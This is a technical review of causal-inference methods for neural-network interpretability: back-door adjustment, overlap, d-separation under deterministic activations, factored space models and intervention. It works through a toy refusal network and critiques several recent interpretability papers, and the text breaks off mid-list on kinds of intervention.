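Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs any of this. In a 2025 essay discussed by Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and co-workers propose judging methods by their success on proxy tasks, chosen so that doing well on them would mean progress towards a real goal. On this view, if a method finds hidden flaws in models or makes them safer, it matters little whether it has identified a unique causal variable. They propose this partly because training loss is weak evidence about learned features.

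Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Identification means ruling out such alternatives, so the pragmatist needs it too. They cite methods that worked until conditions changed. Edits to a model's knowledge reverted when someone paraphrased the question, and probes on autoencoder features failed on data unlike their training data.

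The reply is convincing for claims that have to hold in new situations, including most claims about safety, but less so as an argument for formal identification in every study. Testing on paraphrases and unfamiliar data would have exposed the same failures, and a pragmatist can do that without drawing a graph. Joshi and colleagues grant that working methods may be enough for exploration. Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claims. Some useful work needs no such claims; for example, a monitor that warns of an impending refusal only has to predict it.

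In the toy network, the model refuses every prompt on which A = 2, so A = 2 is a reliable sign of refusal. But setting A to 2 is no use for making the model refuse, because it leaves the decision unchanged on all eight kinds of prompt.

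## Estimating a component's effect from recorded activations

Since A predicts refusal much better than it controls it, a researcher who has only recordings needs a way to separate the two. Back-door adjustment does this in five steps:

1. From the graph, list every back-door path between the component and the behaviour.
2. Choose an adjustment set that blocks them all and contains no descendant of the component.
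3. Check overlap, that is, whether the component still takes the values of interest among recordings that agree on the adjustment set.
4. Estimate how the behaviour changes with the component within these groups, and average the results.
5. Compare the adjusted estimate with the unadjusted one.

The first two steps use only the graph, so a researcher can complete them before looking at any estimate. This order is useful because different adjustment sets can give very different estimates, and a researcher who has already seen them may favour the set that gives the expected one. The comparison in the last step shows how much the adjustment changed the estimate, but not whether the adjustment was correct, since a badly chosen set changes the estimate too.

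### The procedure on the toy network

Across the eight kinds of prompt, the average refusal score is 1.5 when A = 0, 5.5 when A = 1 and 9.5 when A = 2. The unadjusted slope is therefore 4 points per unit of A. But because Y = A + 3B, setting A one unit higher adds only 1 point.

The only back-door path is A ← U → B → Y, and holding U fixed blocks it. Splitting the recordings by U gives these average scores:

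| | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | never occurs |
| U = 1 | never occurs | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| All recordings | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

In both groups the score rises by 1 when A rises by 1, so the adjusted slope is 1. Holding B fixed also gives a slope of 1. Each value of B occurs on two kinds of prompt, which differ by one unit in A and one point in score. With B = 2, for example, the scores are 7 and 8. The unadjusted slope is 3 points higher because B is on average one unit higher for each extra unit of A, and each unit of B adds 3 points to the score.

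U and B give the same slope, but B works better in a small sample. When B is fixed, only A moves the score, so two recordings with the same B and different values of A are enough. If a researcher fixes U instead, W still moves the score up and down by 3 points, and it takes more recordings to average this out.

If the network has no arrow from A to Y, so that Y = 3B, the unadjusted slope is still 3, even though A has no effect on Y. Holding U or B fixed gives the correct slope of 0.

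Ranking components by how well they predict a behaviour would keep this useless component near the top of the list. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking neurons in attention heads. One sorts each neuron's activations into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about a prompt's category. The other sets the neuron to zero and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls. The rankings can disagree because the binning score doesn't use the model's output probabilities. In the toy network, knowing A gives half a bit of information about whether the model refuses. If we removed the arrow from A to Y and lowered the refusal threshold from 7 to 6, the model would refuse exactly the same prompts, and knowing A would still give half a bit.

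### What remains of a component after adjustment

Activations vary continuously, and an adjustment set may contain many variables, so few recordings have the same values for all of them. Researchers therefore use predictive models instead of grouping recordings. One popular method is double machine learning, which *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends for logged data with many variables. It trains one model to predict the treatment (here, the component's activation) from the adjustment set and another to predict the outcome from the same set. It then estimates the effect from the residuals, the parts of the treatment and outcome that the models do not predict.

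In the toy network we can do this by hand. Given U, A has mean U + 1/2 and residual V − 1/2, while Y has mean 7U + 2 and residual (V − 1/2) + 3(W − 1/2). Because V and W are independent, regressing Y's residual on A's gives a slope of 1.

The estimate in this calculation comes from the variation in A that remains after adjustment for U. All of that variation is due to V, which affects the refusal score only through A, so V acts like a natural experiment. Without such a cause, A would not vary after the adjustment, and its effect could not be estimated this way.

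Double machine learning can hide this problem. A flexible model with access to enough upstream activations would predict a component almost perfectly, leaving a residual that consists mostly of the model's own errors, but the method would still return an estimate. The variance of the component's residual is therefore worth reporting with any such estimate.

### Controls that make the estimate worse

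Holding more variables fixed than necessary can make the estimate wrong. For example, suppose the toy network has a third component, C = A + W, which affects nothing. The table gives the slope of Y on A for several choices of what to hold fixed.

| Held fixed | Slope of Y on A | Satisfies the back-door criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | no |
| U | 1 | yes |
| B | 1 | yes |
| W | 4 | no |
| V | 7 | no |
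| U and C | −2 | no |
| C | 1 | no |
| U and V | undefined | yes |

Adding C to a valid adjustment set changes the estimate from 1 to −2, which makes A appear to suppress refusal. C is a descendant of A and a collider on the path A → C ← W → B → Y. When C is fixed, W has to fall by 1 whenever A rises by 1. This lowers B by 1 and the score by 3, while A's own effect adds 1 to the score.

Blocking the path opened by holding C fixed would require also holding W or B fixed. But C and W together determine A, as do C and B, so either choice would fix A as well. The only solution is to leave C out of the adjustment set.

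Adjusting for C alone gives the correct slope, although it fails the criterion, because two biases happen to cancel. The open back-door path adds 3, and conditioning on the collider subtracts 3. If B were 3U + W instead of 2U + W, holding C fixed would give a slope of 2.5, while the true effect of A would still be 1. Getting the expected number is therefore poor evidence that an adjustment set is valid.

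Holding V fixed causes a different problem, because it removes the variation in A that was free of confounding. A then changes only when U does. A change in U from 0 to 1 adds 1 point to the refusal score through A and 6 through B, which gives the slope of 7. This happens even though V is neither a descendant of A nor a collider between A and the refusal score.

*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) notes that conditioning on a descendant can block part of the effect as well as open new paths. Both problems are easy to overlook in a network. For example, if a researcher controls for topic using a classifier that reads a late layer, the classifier's output may well depend on the component under study. A classifier that reads only the prompt, or a layer before the component, avoids this dependence.

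### Why a component's parents are not a usable adjustment set

A component's parents always satisfy the back-door criterion, but holding them all fixed also fixes the component, as with U and V in the toy network. The component's residuals are then all zero, so the slope is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

In *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, Chen and Darwiche (2024) write the overlap requirement that fails here as P(a | z) > 0 for every value a of the component and every value z that the adjustment set takes. They show that without a condition of this kind, an effect can be unidentifiable even if every variable in the graph is recorded. They also note that such a condition can contradict the assumption that a variable is an exact function of its parents. The condition and the assumption always conflict when the adjustment set is the component's full set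 of parents, unless the component never varies.

Partial failures of overlap are harder to notice. In the toy network's recordings, A is 0 or 1 when U = 0, and 1 or 2 when U = 1, so A = 0 never occurs with U = 1. The researcher can still estimate the average refusal score for that combination by assuming that each unit of A adds the same amount everywhere. This gives 8.5 − 1 = 7.5, which is correct.

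The same assumption fails for the decision to refuse, which requires a score of at least 7. With U = 0 the model never refuses, and with U = 1 it refuses every recorded prompt, so within each group the refusal rate doesn't change with A. The adjusted estimate of A's effect on refusals is therefore zero, but setting A to 1 instead of 0 doubles the refusal rate from one quarter to one half. This is because half the prompts with U = 1 would get a score of 6 if A were 0. A changes the decision only for these prompts, and they never naturally have A = 0.

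In a transformer, blocking every back-door path can make overlap impossible. This can happen with an MLP neuron at the token position where the model produces its output. All of the neuron's parents add to the residual stream at that position, so the architecture permits an arrow from each parent directly to the output. On a cautious graph that keeps every permitted arrow, each parent creates a back-door path, neuron ← parent → output, that can be blocked only by holding that parent fixed. Satisfying the criterion therefore requires holding all the parents fixed, but together they determine the neuron, so it can no longer vary.

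Adjustment works only with a coarser set of variables that leaves some of the component's causes free to vary. To show that such a set still blocks every backdoor path, the researcher has to justify deleting arrows from the graph by arguing that some cause of the component, like V in the toy network, affects the behaviour only through the component.

### Coarser adjustment sets

One coarser option is to adjust for a summary of the upstream activations instead of the activations themselves. *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies linear models in which a high-dimensional confounder affects both treatment and outcome, each through a low-dimensional summary. Adjusting for either summary is valid, but the treatment-side summary gives a less precise estimate because it leaves more of the confounder's influence on the outcome as noise.

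These models add independent noise to the treatment, whereas an ordinary forward pass has none. Without that noise, the treatment-side summary determines the treatment, so we can adjust only for the outcome-side summary. In the toy network, suppose we treat the whole prompt (U, V, W) as the confounder. The treatment-side summary, which feeds the component, is U + V, which equals A. The outcome-side summary, which reaches the refusal score by other routes, is 2U + W, which equals B, so we can estimate A's effect by holding B fixed.

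However, constructing such a summary requires knowing how the prompt affects the behaviour through paths that bypass the component. A researcher who can work this out from the weights could usually calculate the component's effect directly.

The same conflict between blocking and overlap arises when statisticians adjust for the content of a text. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, represent each text by learned features and keep a subset that predicts the treatment. They tested this on newsgroup posts, with a simulated treatment and outcome and a true effect of 2. In one test, both treatment and outcome depended on whether the post was about computers, and the unadjusted estimate was off by 0.153.

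They then matched treated with untreated posts that had similar features. With all the features, the error fell to 0.036, but only 0.29% of the treated posts had a match. With the selected subset, the error was 0.031 and 15.25% had one. Double machine learning on ordinary text embeddings did worse than no adjustment, with an error of 0.187. The selected subset improved overlap, but only 65% of its confidence intervals contained the true effect, compared with 91% for the full set.

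Zhong and colleagues assign their treatment partly at random, so overlap is possible in principle. Their selection rule adds features until the rest no longer help to predict the treatment, which would not transfer well to a network component. If U, V and W were the candidates for A, the rule would add both U and V and stop only when A no longer varied given those two.

### Earlier methods for inputs

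The first causal attribution methods for neural networks studied inputs instead of internal components. This avoided the overlap problem, because one can run the network on input combinations that are missing from the data. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, set one input to a value α and average the output over the other inputs, which keep their recorded distribution. This is the adjustment formula with all the other inputs as the adjustment set. To save computation, they approximate the average from the means and covariances of the inputs.

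The method assumes that no input causes another, though inputs may share a hidden cause. Neighbouring pixels, for example, are correlated, but painting over one leaves the others unchanged. Setting one input therefore doesn't change the distribution of the others.

The 2019 method allows correlated inputs, so Reddy and colleagues overstate this assumption when they call it independence. They build networks with arrows between inputs, which can also capture the effects of one input through another, but their method assumes that the inputs have no hidden shared causes. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same assumption to separate an input's own contribution from what it passes on from other inputs.

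None of these methods applies directly to internal components, because setting a component can change all the later ones. Holding those later components at their recorded values would block part of the effect.

### Adjusting for topic when locating toxicity

*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) uses adjustment to investigate which MLP layers are responsible when a language model writes something toxic. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others, so a layer that only responds to politics could look responsible for toxicity.

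The graph has four nodes: the conversation topic, the query, the activations of one MLP and a label for whether the response is toxic. The topic has arrows to the query and to toxicity. The query affects toxicity both directly and through the MLP. The quantity of interest is the indirect effect, which is how much toxicity would change if the MLP had the activations that another query would produce and everything else stayed the same.

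Fotouhi and colleagues estimated this effect by running each prompt once, recording the MLP activations and reweighting the responses, without setting any activation. When comparing one query with another, they gave a response to the first more weight if its activations and topic would also be likely with the second. They calculated the weights with entropy balancing, a method for finding weights that remove the correlation between the query and the variables to be balanced while staying as even as possible. For every toxic response, they averaged over 200 randomly chosen other queries, and they clamped the most extreme 5% of values at each end.

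The two models, Bloomz (1.7 billion parameters) and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to elicit toxic text. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of the Bloomz responses and 5.2% of the Phi-3-mini responses as toxic. A clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into three topics. Adjusting for topic made the estimated contributions more even across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues concluded that toxicity is less localised than it appears without adjustment.

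Fotouhi and colleagues' estimator needs the adjustment because it relies on recorded associations. They also present the adjustment as a correction to activation patching, but their argument for this is much weaker. When a researcher patches a component, the prompt stays the same and the intervention removes every arrow into the component, so the topic can't create a spurious association between the component and the output. If the two prompts differ in topic as well as in toxicity, the topic can still affect what the patched-in activation represents, but that is a problem with the choice of prompts.

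The graph's arrow from topic to response is also questionable. A language model gets the topic only through the prompt, so if the query node contained the whole prompt, there would be no separate arrow from the topic. The arrow makes sense only because the analysis uses a compressed version of the query. A text encoder turned each query into 768 numbers, and Fotouhi and colleagues reduced both these and the MLP activations to 25 dimensions.

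They did this to improve overlap, their estimator's requirement that any query be possible with any activations. As they acknowledge, the query determines the activations, so this requirement may not hold. Compression helps by making different queries look more alike, but it also discards information about the prompt. Any discarded information that affects both the MLP and toxicity becomes a hidden shared cause, and three topic labels can recover only a little of it. The clustering also appears to use the same query embeddings. If so, the labels create another overlap problem, because a query from one cluster could never occur with the topic label of another.

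Toxicity rates also differed little between topics: 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini. Such a weak confounder is unlikely to explain much of the apparent localisation. The flatter curves show that the estimates are sensitive to the adjustment, but the weighting method itself could have flattened them. The obvious test is to mask the identified MLPs and check whether toxicity falls, which Fotouhi and colleagues left to future work.

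### How far recorded associations are from actual effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) later made this kind of comparison for other behaviours in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They studied learned features in four language models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B) on tasks such as naming a country's capital. The outcome was the log-probability of the answer. They compared the slope that a linear probe finds in recorded activations with what they call the intervention attribution, the average effect of a small change to the activations. A researcher can calculate this effect from the network's gradients with one backward pass per prompt.

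They prove that the difference between the probe's prediction and the attribution is made up of exactly three terms:

- an omitted-variable term, for other activations that vary along with the feature in the recordings but which the intervention leaves alone;
- a Stein residual, which arises when the output is a curved function of the activations, so that the slope across prompts differs from the average local slope;
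- a covariance term, which arises when the size of the change varies between prompts together with the model's sensitivity to it. It is subtracted from the other two, and it is zero when the change is the same on every prompt.

In the toy network, the probe's slope is 4 and the attribution of A is 1. The score is a linear function of A and B, and raising A by one unit is the same change on every prompt, so the Stein residual and the covariance term are both zero. The omitted-variable term is 3, which is the contribution of B.

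In the real models, the gap was far larger. For features selected by a method that tests statistical importance, the attribution was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. Both the omitted-variable term and the Stein residual were substantial, so a linear estimate would have been inaccurate even with every shared cause recorded.

Guo and colleagues then changed the activations and measured the effect. For small changes, the attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly. When removing a single feature entirely had an effect, the gradients predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe's figures are low partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted practically no effect for about a third of the selected features that had one, mostly because those features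 were active only at token positions the probe didn't read.

The attribution was off by more than half in most cases when the change was five times as large as a feature's highest recorded activation. It was still better than the importance score and the probe's slope for choosing which feature to use. When the change was as large as the highest recorded activation, the attribution picked out the feature with the largest effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, while the importance score did so in three and the probe's slope in one.

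In these experiments, Guo and colleagues compared effects with associations that were mostly unadjusted. They kept the task, the answer and the prompt length fixed but did not control for other components, so we can't infer from the size of the gap how well a good adjustment set would have done. A separate theorem of theirs covers adjusted estimates. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the recordings, no statistic calculated from the recordings can determine its effect without further assumptions about the network's response. In their held-out data, nearly all of a typical change lay outside the recorded variation, partly because each group contained at most eleven prompts. More prompts would cover more directions.

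Gradients take little compute, so adjustment is mainly useful to researchers who have saved activations but no access to the model, or who study outcomes without a gradient. GPT-4's toxicity labels are one such outcome, because one can't differentiate them with respect to an activation in Bloomz.

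## Testing a graph when every node is computed from others

An adjusted estimate can be no better than the graph it relies on, but recordings offer a way to check the graph. D-separation turns a drawing into a list of independences that the data should contain. For the toy network, the list includes these:

- A is independent of W, and B is independent of V.
- Given U, A is independent of B.
- Given A and B, the refusal score Y is independent of U, V and W.

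The eight kinds of prompt satisfy all of them. A wrong graph can fail such a test. For example, if a researcher leaves out the arrow U → B, the only remaining path between A and B is A → Y ← B, which the collider Y blocks, so the graph implies that A and B are independent. But in the recordings, B averages 0.5 when A = 0 and 2.5 when A = 2, so this graph is wrong.

The prediction about Y is especially strict in a network without noise, because A and B should completely determine the score. If Y still varies among recordings with the same values of A and B, the graph is missing an arrow into Y.

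A prediction can also fail because of the prompts. Suppose a researcher collects only prompts on which V equals U. B is then 0 or 1 when V = 0, and 2 or 3 when V = 1, so V and B are dependent even though every arrow in the graph is correct. D-separation guarantees independence only if the external inputs are independent, so a researcher can't tell from a failed test alone whether the arrows are wrong or the inputs are dependent.

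### Why independence does not imply separation

These tests use the graph to predict independence in the data. If the graph is right and the inputs are independent, separation implies independence. Researchers often want to infer the graph from the data instead. They find that a component and a behaviour are independent given some other variables, and conclude that no arrow connects them.

This conclusion needs graph faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those that d-separation predicts.

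Faithfulness is a mild assumption for many systems, but Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, warn that variables computed exactly from their parents frequently violate it. They cite a proof that a graph of yes-or-no variables has zero chance of violating faithfulness if its probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous range. But an activation is an exact function of its parents, so its probabilities given their values are all 0 or 1, which random draws would never produce.

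Their example applies directly to a network with the chain X → H → Y, where X is the prompt, H is an activation computed from it, and Y is the behaviour. Once X is known, H is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. H and Y are therefore independent given X, even though H causes Y and X does not d-separate them in the graph.

In the toy network, fixing U and V fixes A, so A is independent of the refusal score given U and V. This would still be true if the score were 100A + 3B. A researcher who took this independence as evidence of no effect would reach the same conclusion about every component, because a component cannot vary once its parents are fixed. This lack of overlap also makes a component's parents useless for adjustment.

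Algorithms that learn graphs from data can do worse. Under faithfulness, an arrow connects two nodes exactly when no set of other nodes makes them independent, so many algorithms delete an arrow once they find a set that does. On the toy network, an algorithm that tried every set would delete all six arrows. Fixing U and V removes A → Y, and fixing U and W removes B → Y. Fixing Y removes the other four arrows, which run from bits to components, because each of the eight prompts has a different score, so the score determines the value of every other node.

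Fixing the whole prompt makes every activation in a transformer constant, which limits what recordings can show. Every component reads a sum that includes the embedded prompt, so a cautious graph with the prompt as one node X has an arrow from X to every component. Any two components are then connected by the path component ← X → component, which is blocked only by fixing X. The graph therefore implies independence between components only when X is fixed, and that independence holds automatically, whatever the other arrows are. Recordings can test independence between components only if the graph omits some arrows from the prompt, as the toy network's graph does.

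A nearly exact dependence causes much the same problem, because it leaves the test too little variation in the component to find an effect.

### D-separation, with a capital D

One remedy is to use D-separation, with a capital D, a criterion that accounts for which nodes are exact functions of their parents. Shachter (2013), in *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence*, the online reissue of a 1991 conference paper, traces it to work by Geiger, Verma and Pearl from 1990 and to his own earlier papers. His test for whether a set Z separates two variables adds one step to the line-drawing procedure for ordinary d-separation. Before joining nodes that share a child, one goes through the graph in order and, for each node outside Z that is an exact function of its parents, replaces each arrow from that node to a child with arrows from the node's parents to that child.

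The extra step amounts to substituting the node's formula into its children's formulas. In the chain X → H → Y, with X held fixed, it replaces H → Y with X → Y. H and Y are then connected only through X, so the procedure gives the correct result that they are independent given X.

A test is informative about an arrow only if deleting the arrow changes what D-separation predicts. Fixing both U and V is useless for testing the arrow A → Y, because D-separation predicts that A and Y are independent with or without it. Fixing only U is informative, because A and Y remain connected through V if the arrow is present and are separated if it is absent. The adjusted slope of 1 therefore contradicts the graph without the arrow.

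*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) handles a similar problem by ordering its tests. The method combines measurements such as river runoff from several catchments and adds a variable that labels the catchment. The label determines the catchment's altitude, so holding it fixed would hide any effect of altitude. The algorithm therefore tests for effects of altitude first, without holding the label fixed, and then tests whether the label explains anything more. The equivalent in a network would be to leave the prompt out of the conditioning set, but the prompt, unlike a label, is a real shared cause, so leaving it out would let it confound the tests.

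D-separation can also miss independences, because it uses the fact that a node is a function of its parents but not which function it is. In the toy network, A and B are independent given Y because the score determines the whole prompt. D-separation still connects them through U, since they would be dependent given Y for most other functions.

### Factored space models

In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is with graphs themselves. Their example has a list of numbers H, its average M, and a later variable T that equals M plus noise. T is independent of H given M, and also independent of M given H, because H determines M.

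D-separation obeys a rule called the intersection property. If M separates T from H, and H separates T from M, then T must be separated from both of them together with nothing held fixed. Here T depends on them, so no graph can have exactly the right separations. Shachter explains that the rule fails for the probabilities here because it requires every combination of values to be possible, and a list never occurs with the wrong average. An interpretability researcher creates the same situation by putting a layer's activations and a feature computed from them in one graph.

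Garrabrant and colleagues write that even D-separation does not cover this case, but Shachter's version of the procedure appears to cover it. For M and T given H, the procedure replaces M → T with H → T, and M and T are then separated. For H and T given M, it doesn't change the arrows because M is in the conditioning set, and H and T are again separated. The toy network's A and B given Y are a clearer example of what the procedure misses.

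A factored space model uses no arrows and describes every possible case as a combination of independent background variables, with everything else a function of them. For the toy network, the background variables are U, V and W, and the eight kinds of prompt are the corners of a cube. The central concept is a variable's history, which is roughly the set of background variables it still depends on once certain things are known. More exactly, it is the smallest set of background variables that determines the variable in the cases still possible and whose values in those cases can be combined freely with those of the other background variables. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no background variables.

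| Known | History of A | History of B | Structurally independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | U, V | U, W | no |
| U | V | W | yes |
| U and V | none | W | yes |
| Y | none | none | yes |

Structural independence handles the case that d-separation misses. The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent in every distribution that keeps the background variables independent. If a component's history is empty, the researcher knows that the component has become constant.

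An independence in the recordings may still hold only because of the particular distribution of prompts. For example, a component that equals 1 when U and V differ and 0 when they agree is computed from U, but it is independent of U if V is a fair bit. If V were 1 on three quarters of prompts, the component would depend on U statistically. Factored space models remove the violations of faithfulness that exact functions cause, but a researcher who infers structure from independence still needs an assumption about the probabilities.

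Applying them to a language model would also be difficult. The theory covers finite sets of discrete cases, whereas activations are close to continuous. It also requires independent background variables, and the words of a real prompt are not independent. One can always treat the whole prompt as a single background variable, but then every component that varies has the same history, and fixing the prompt makes all the histories empty. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an application of interest but do not develop it.

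The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series on choosing between candidate circuits, recommends factored space models because each neuron is a function of the layer below, so "no faithful DAG exists over network activations" (a DAG is a directed graph without cycles). The post summarises this as determinism breaking d-separation, which overstates the problem. In a noiseless network, d-separation still implies independence, so the tests that can refute a graph remain valid.

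### D-separation without probabilities

*Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes what d-separation means without using probability. It starts from noninterference, a property studied in computer security. A program has this property if changing its secret inputs can never change its public outputs.

In their model, each node is a function of its parents and of a private term, which represents everything that affects the node but is missing from the graph. To find out whether two nodes u and v are separated given a set Z, one imagines the following experiment:

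1. Start with the nodes in Z at chosen values.
2. Change u by altering its private term, or the private terms of ancestors that can reach it without going through Z.
3. If this disturbs a node in Z, restore it by altering its own private term or those of its ancestors, again without going through Z. If the repair disturbs another node in Z, repair that one too.
4. Once every node in Z is back at its chosen value and u still has its new value, compare v with its original value.

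The nodes u and v are semantically separated if v never changes, whatever the functions, values and repairs. The main theorem is that this happens exactly when Z d-separates u and v. Zhang and colleagues checked the proof with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The repairs make the collider rule easier to understand. If U changes from 0 to 1 and A has to stay at 1, one way to restore A is to change V from 1 to 0, so holding A fixed links U and V.

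The theorem also yields a test that needs no statistics. If the graph separates two nodes with nothing held fixed, then changing one of them by altering only its own private term or those of its ancestors must leave the other unchanged. A single counterexample refutes the graph. In the toy network, the prompts U = 1, V = 0, W = 0 and U = 1, V = 1, W = 0 differ only in V, and B is 2 on both, as the graph predicts. The test suits neural networks well because a forward pass is exactly repeatable, though it is hard to change only one property of a prompt in real text.

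Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Two nodes count as separated only if no change can pass between them under any set of functions that fits the graph, but a trained network has only one such set. Zhang and colleagues point out that, with those particular functions, this kind of experiment may miss an error in the graph. Their result does not replace graph faithfulness.

In X → H → Y with X held fixed, Zhang and colleagues' experiment would change H through its private term, and Y could then change as well. An ordinary forward pass has no private terms for activations, so recordings of the network never contain a change in H while X is fixed. A researcher has to alter H directly to see one.

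### Causal Concept Graphs

Researchers have learned graphs from activations despite these problems. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) try to find out how learned features interact while GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer language model from 2019, processes reasoning questions. They built a separate graph for each of three question collections (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA), using 300 questions from each.

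For every question, they recorded the residual stream at layer 12 and averaged it over all token positions. A sparse autoencoder rewrote the average using 256 learned features, of which exactly 13 were active at a time. Meherab and colleagues kept the 64 features that were active most often and fitted a linear model,

C ≈ CW,

where each row of C holds the features for one question, and the entry W_ij is the weight of feature i in predicting feature j. The fitting procedure minimises the squared error plus two penalties, one on large weights and one on cycles. The remaining weights are the arrows of the graph. The three graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows, about 6% of those possible.

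To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues introduced the Causal Fidelity Score. It pairs each of 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with a randomly chosen feature. The test sets each feature to 0 and measures how much the features it points to change. The score is the average ratio of the first feature's effect to the random feature's effect, with each ratio capped at 10. The graphs scored 5.65 on average, compared with 1.03 for features chosen at random, 2.48 for those chosen by the size of their activations and 3.38 for those chosen by their variance.

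Meherab and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their model is linear although a transformer is not, all the features come from one layer, and they tested only GPT-2 Medium. The method that ranks features by variance is a simplified stand-in for an established technique that reruns the network on corrupted inputs. A classifier used the features to identify which collection a question came from with 100% accuracy, but this may only reflect the format of the questions.

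The design has more serious problems that the paper does not list as limits. The most basic is that features of one layer cannot cause one another. All 64 are computed from the same averaged vector, and no position in layer 12 feeds another in that layer. The true causal graph over these features therefore has no arrows. Any association the fit finds must come from elsewhere, mostly the prompt and the earlier layers, which are shared causes of all the features. The autoencoder also adds some, because only 13 features can be active at once, so one feature's activation can prevent another's.

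In the toy network, A and B do not affect each other and are associated only through U. Yet fitting C ≈ CW to A and B on the eight kinds of prompt, ignoring the small penalty on weights, gives an arrow A → B with a weight of 4/3. The arrow's direction is also meaningless, because with two variables the squared error is smallest when the arrow points from the variable with the smaller average square to the one with the larger. If a researcher recorded B in units twice as large, halving every value, the same procedure would draw B → A.

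The score cannot detect this, because Meherab and colleagues ablate features only in the fitted model and never rerun GPT-2 with a feature changed. Setting feature i to 0 in the fitted model changes the prediction for feature j by W_ij times the recorded value of feature i, so the measured effect of a feature is its total recorded activation multiplied by the average weight of its outgoing arrows. For the toy network, setting A to 0 in the fitted model lowers the predicted B by 4/3 on average, but setting A to 0 in the network itself does not change B.

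The comparison with random features is also weak. A feature without outgoing arrows has a measured effect of 0 by definition, and Meherab and colleagues report that many random features have none. The formula replaces this 0 with 0.001, so many ratios reach the cap of 10. They conclude that the reported score is a lower bound, but the score would be about 5.65 if slightly more than half of the pairs reached the cap and the others showed no difference. They suggest comparing only with random features that have outgoing arrows, which would be fairer and could well give a lower score. The score for random choice is 1.032 with a standard deviation of 0.034 on all three collections, which would be a strange coincidence if it depended on the three different graphs.

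Meherab and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001, but they computed these from five random seeds on each collection and used the same 300 questions for fitting and scoring. The p-values show that the procedure gives similar results when repeated, but they are not evidence that any arrow corresponds to an effect in GPT-2.

### A coactivation graph checked in the model

A graph built from correlations can still be useful if someone tests it in the network itself. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer and gave the model prompts such as a question about the capital of China.

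The coactivation graph has an arrow between two features in adjacent layers if their activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt. After features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text were removed, the graph was split into connected groups. Some of these groups seemed to represent a country, and others a relation such as "capital city".

The arrows run from earlier to later layers, as the architecture permits, but a high correlation is still weak evidence for any one of them. Two features that both respond to the word "China" will be active on the same tokens whether or not one affects the other, and a single prompt contains few tokens on which they could differ.

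Deng and colleagues then set a group's features to zero during the forward pass and measured how the next-token probabilities changed. The model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China group, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. They also suppressed one country's group while amplifying another's. When they replaced China with Nigeria this way in a question about China's language, the model answered "English". Across the questions about countries, such replacements produced the expected answer 96% of the time, compared with 83% when they changed only the most influential feature for each concept. For verbs, the average success rate was 48%.

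These results are much stronger evidence than the Causal Fidelity Score because they measure the model's behaviour rather than a fitted equation. But Deng and colleagues chose and combined groups partly by hand. When they changed features, they also replaced the activations at each layer with the autoencoder's output, which discards the error node. Some of the measured change may come from discarding it, although that would hardly explain why amplifying the Nigeria group produces Nigeria's official language.

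The experiments support claims about groups of features and, where Deng and colleagues ablated features one at a time, about single features. They do not test individual arrows, because a group could have the same effect on the output even if its features did not influence each other. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* gives an example of the same difficulty in a toy network. Swapping a candidate circuit's activations between two inputs identified one set of nodes as the best explanation of the network, but all the versions of that circuit with different arrows scored equally well. To test a single arrow, a researcher has to change the earlier feature, hold every other route to the later one fixed, and check whether the later feature changes.

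## Intervening on the component

Setting a component's value inside the running network makes an adjustment set unnecessary. Every back-door path begins with an arrow into the component, and do(A := a) deletes those arrows by replacing A's equation with a constant. In the toy network, the path A ← U → B → Y loses its first arrow, so U can no longer make A and the score Y vary together. If a researcher draws A's value at random for each run, independently of the prompt, the slope of Y on A is 1 without adjusting for any other variable, compared with 4 in the recordings.

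Intervening on A works equally well for shared causes that nobody has drawn or recorded, because it cuts their arrows into A. It also removes the overlap problem, because a researcher can set A to 0 on the prompts with U = 1, where A is never 0 without intervention, and measure the scores.

The remaining difficulties concern which value to set and what else the edit changes.

### Four kinds of intervention

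Researchers mostly use four methods. In each, they run the network up to the component, replace the component's value, let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the output with that of an unedited run on the same prompt. The methods differ in the new value:

- Zero ablation uses 0.
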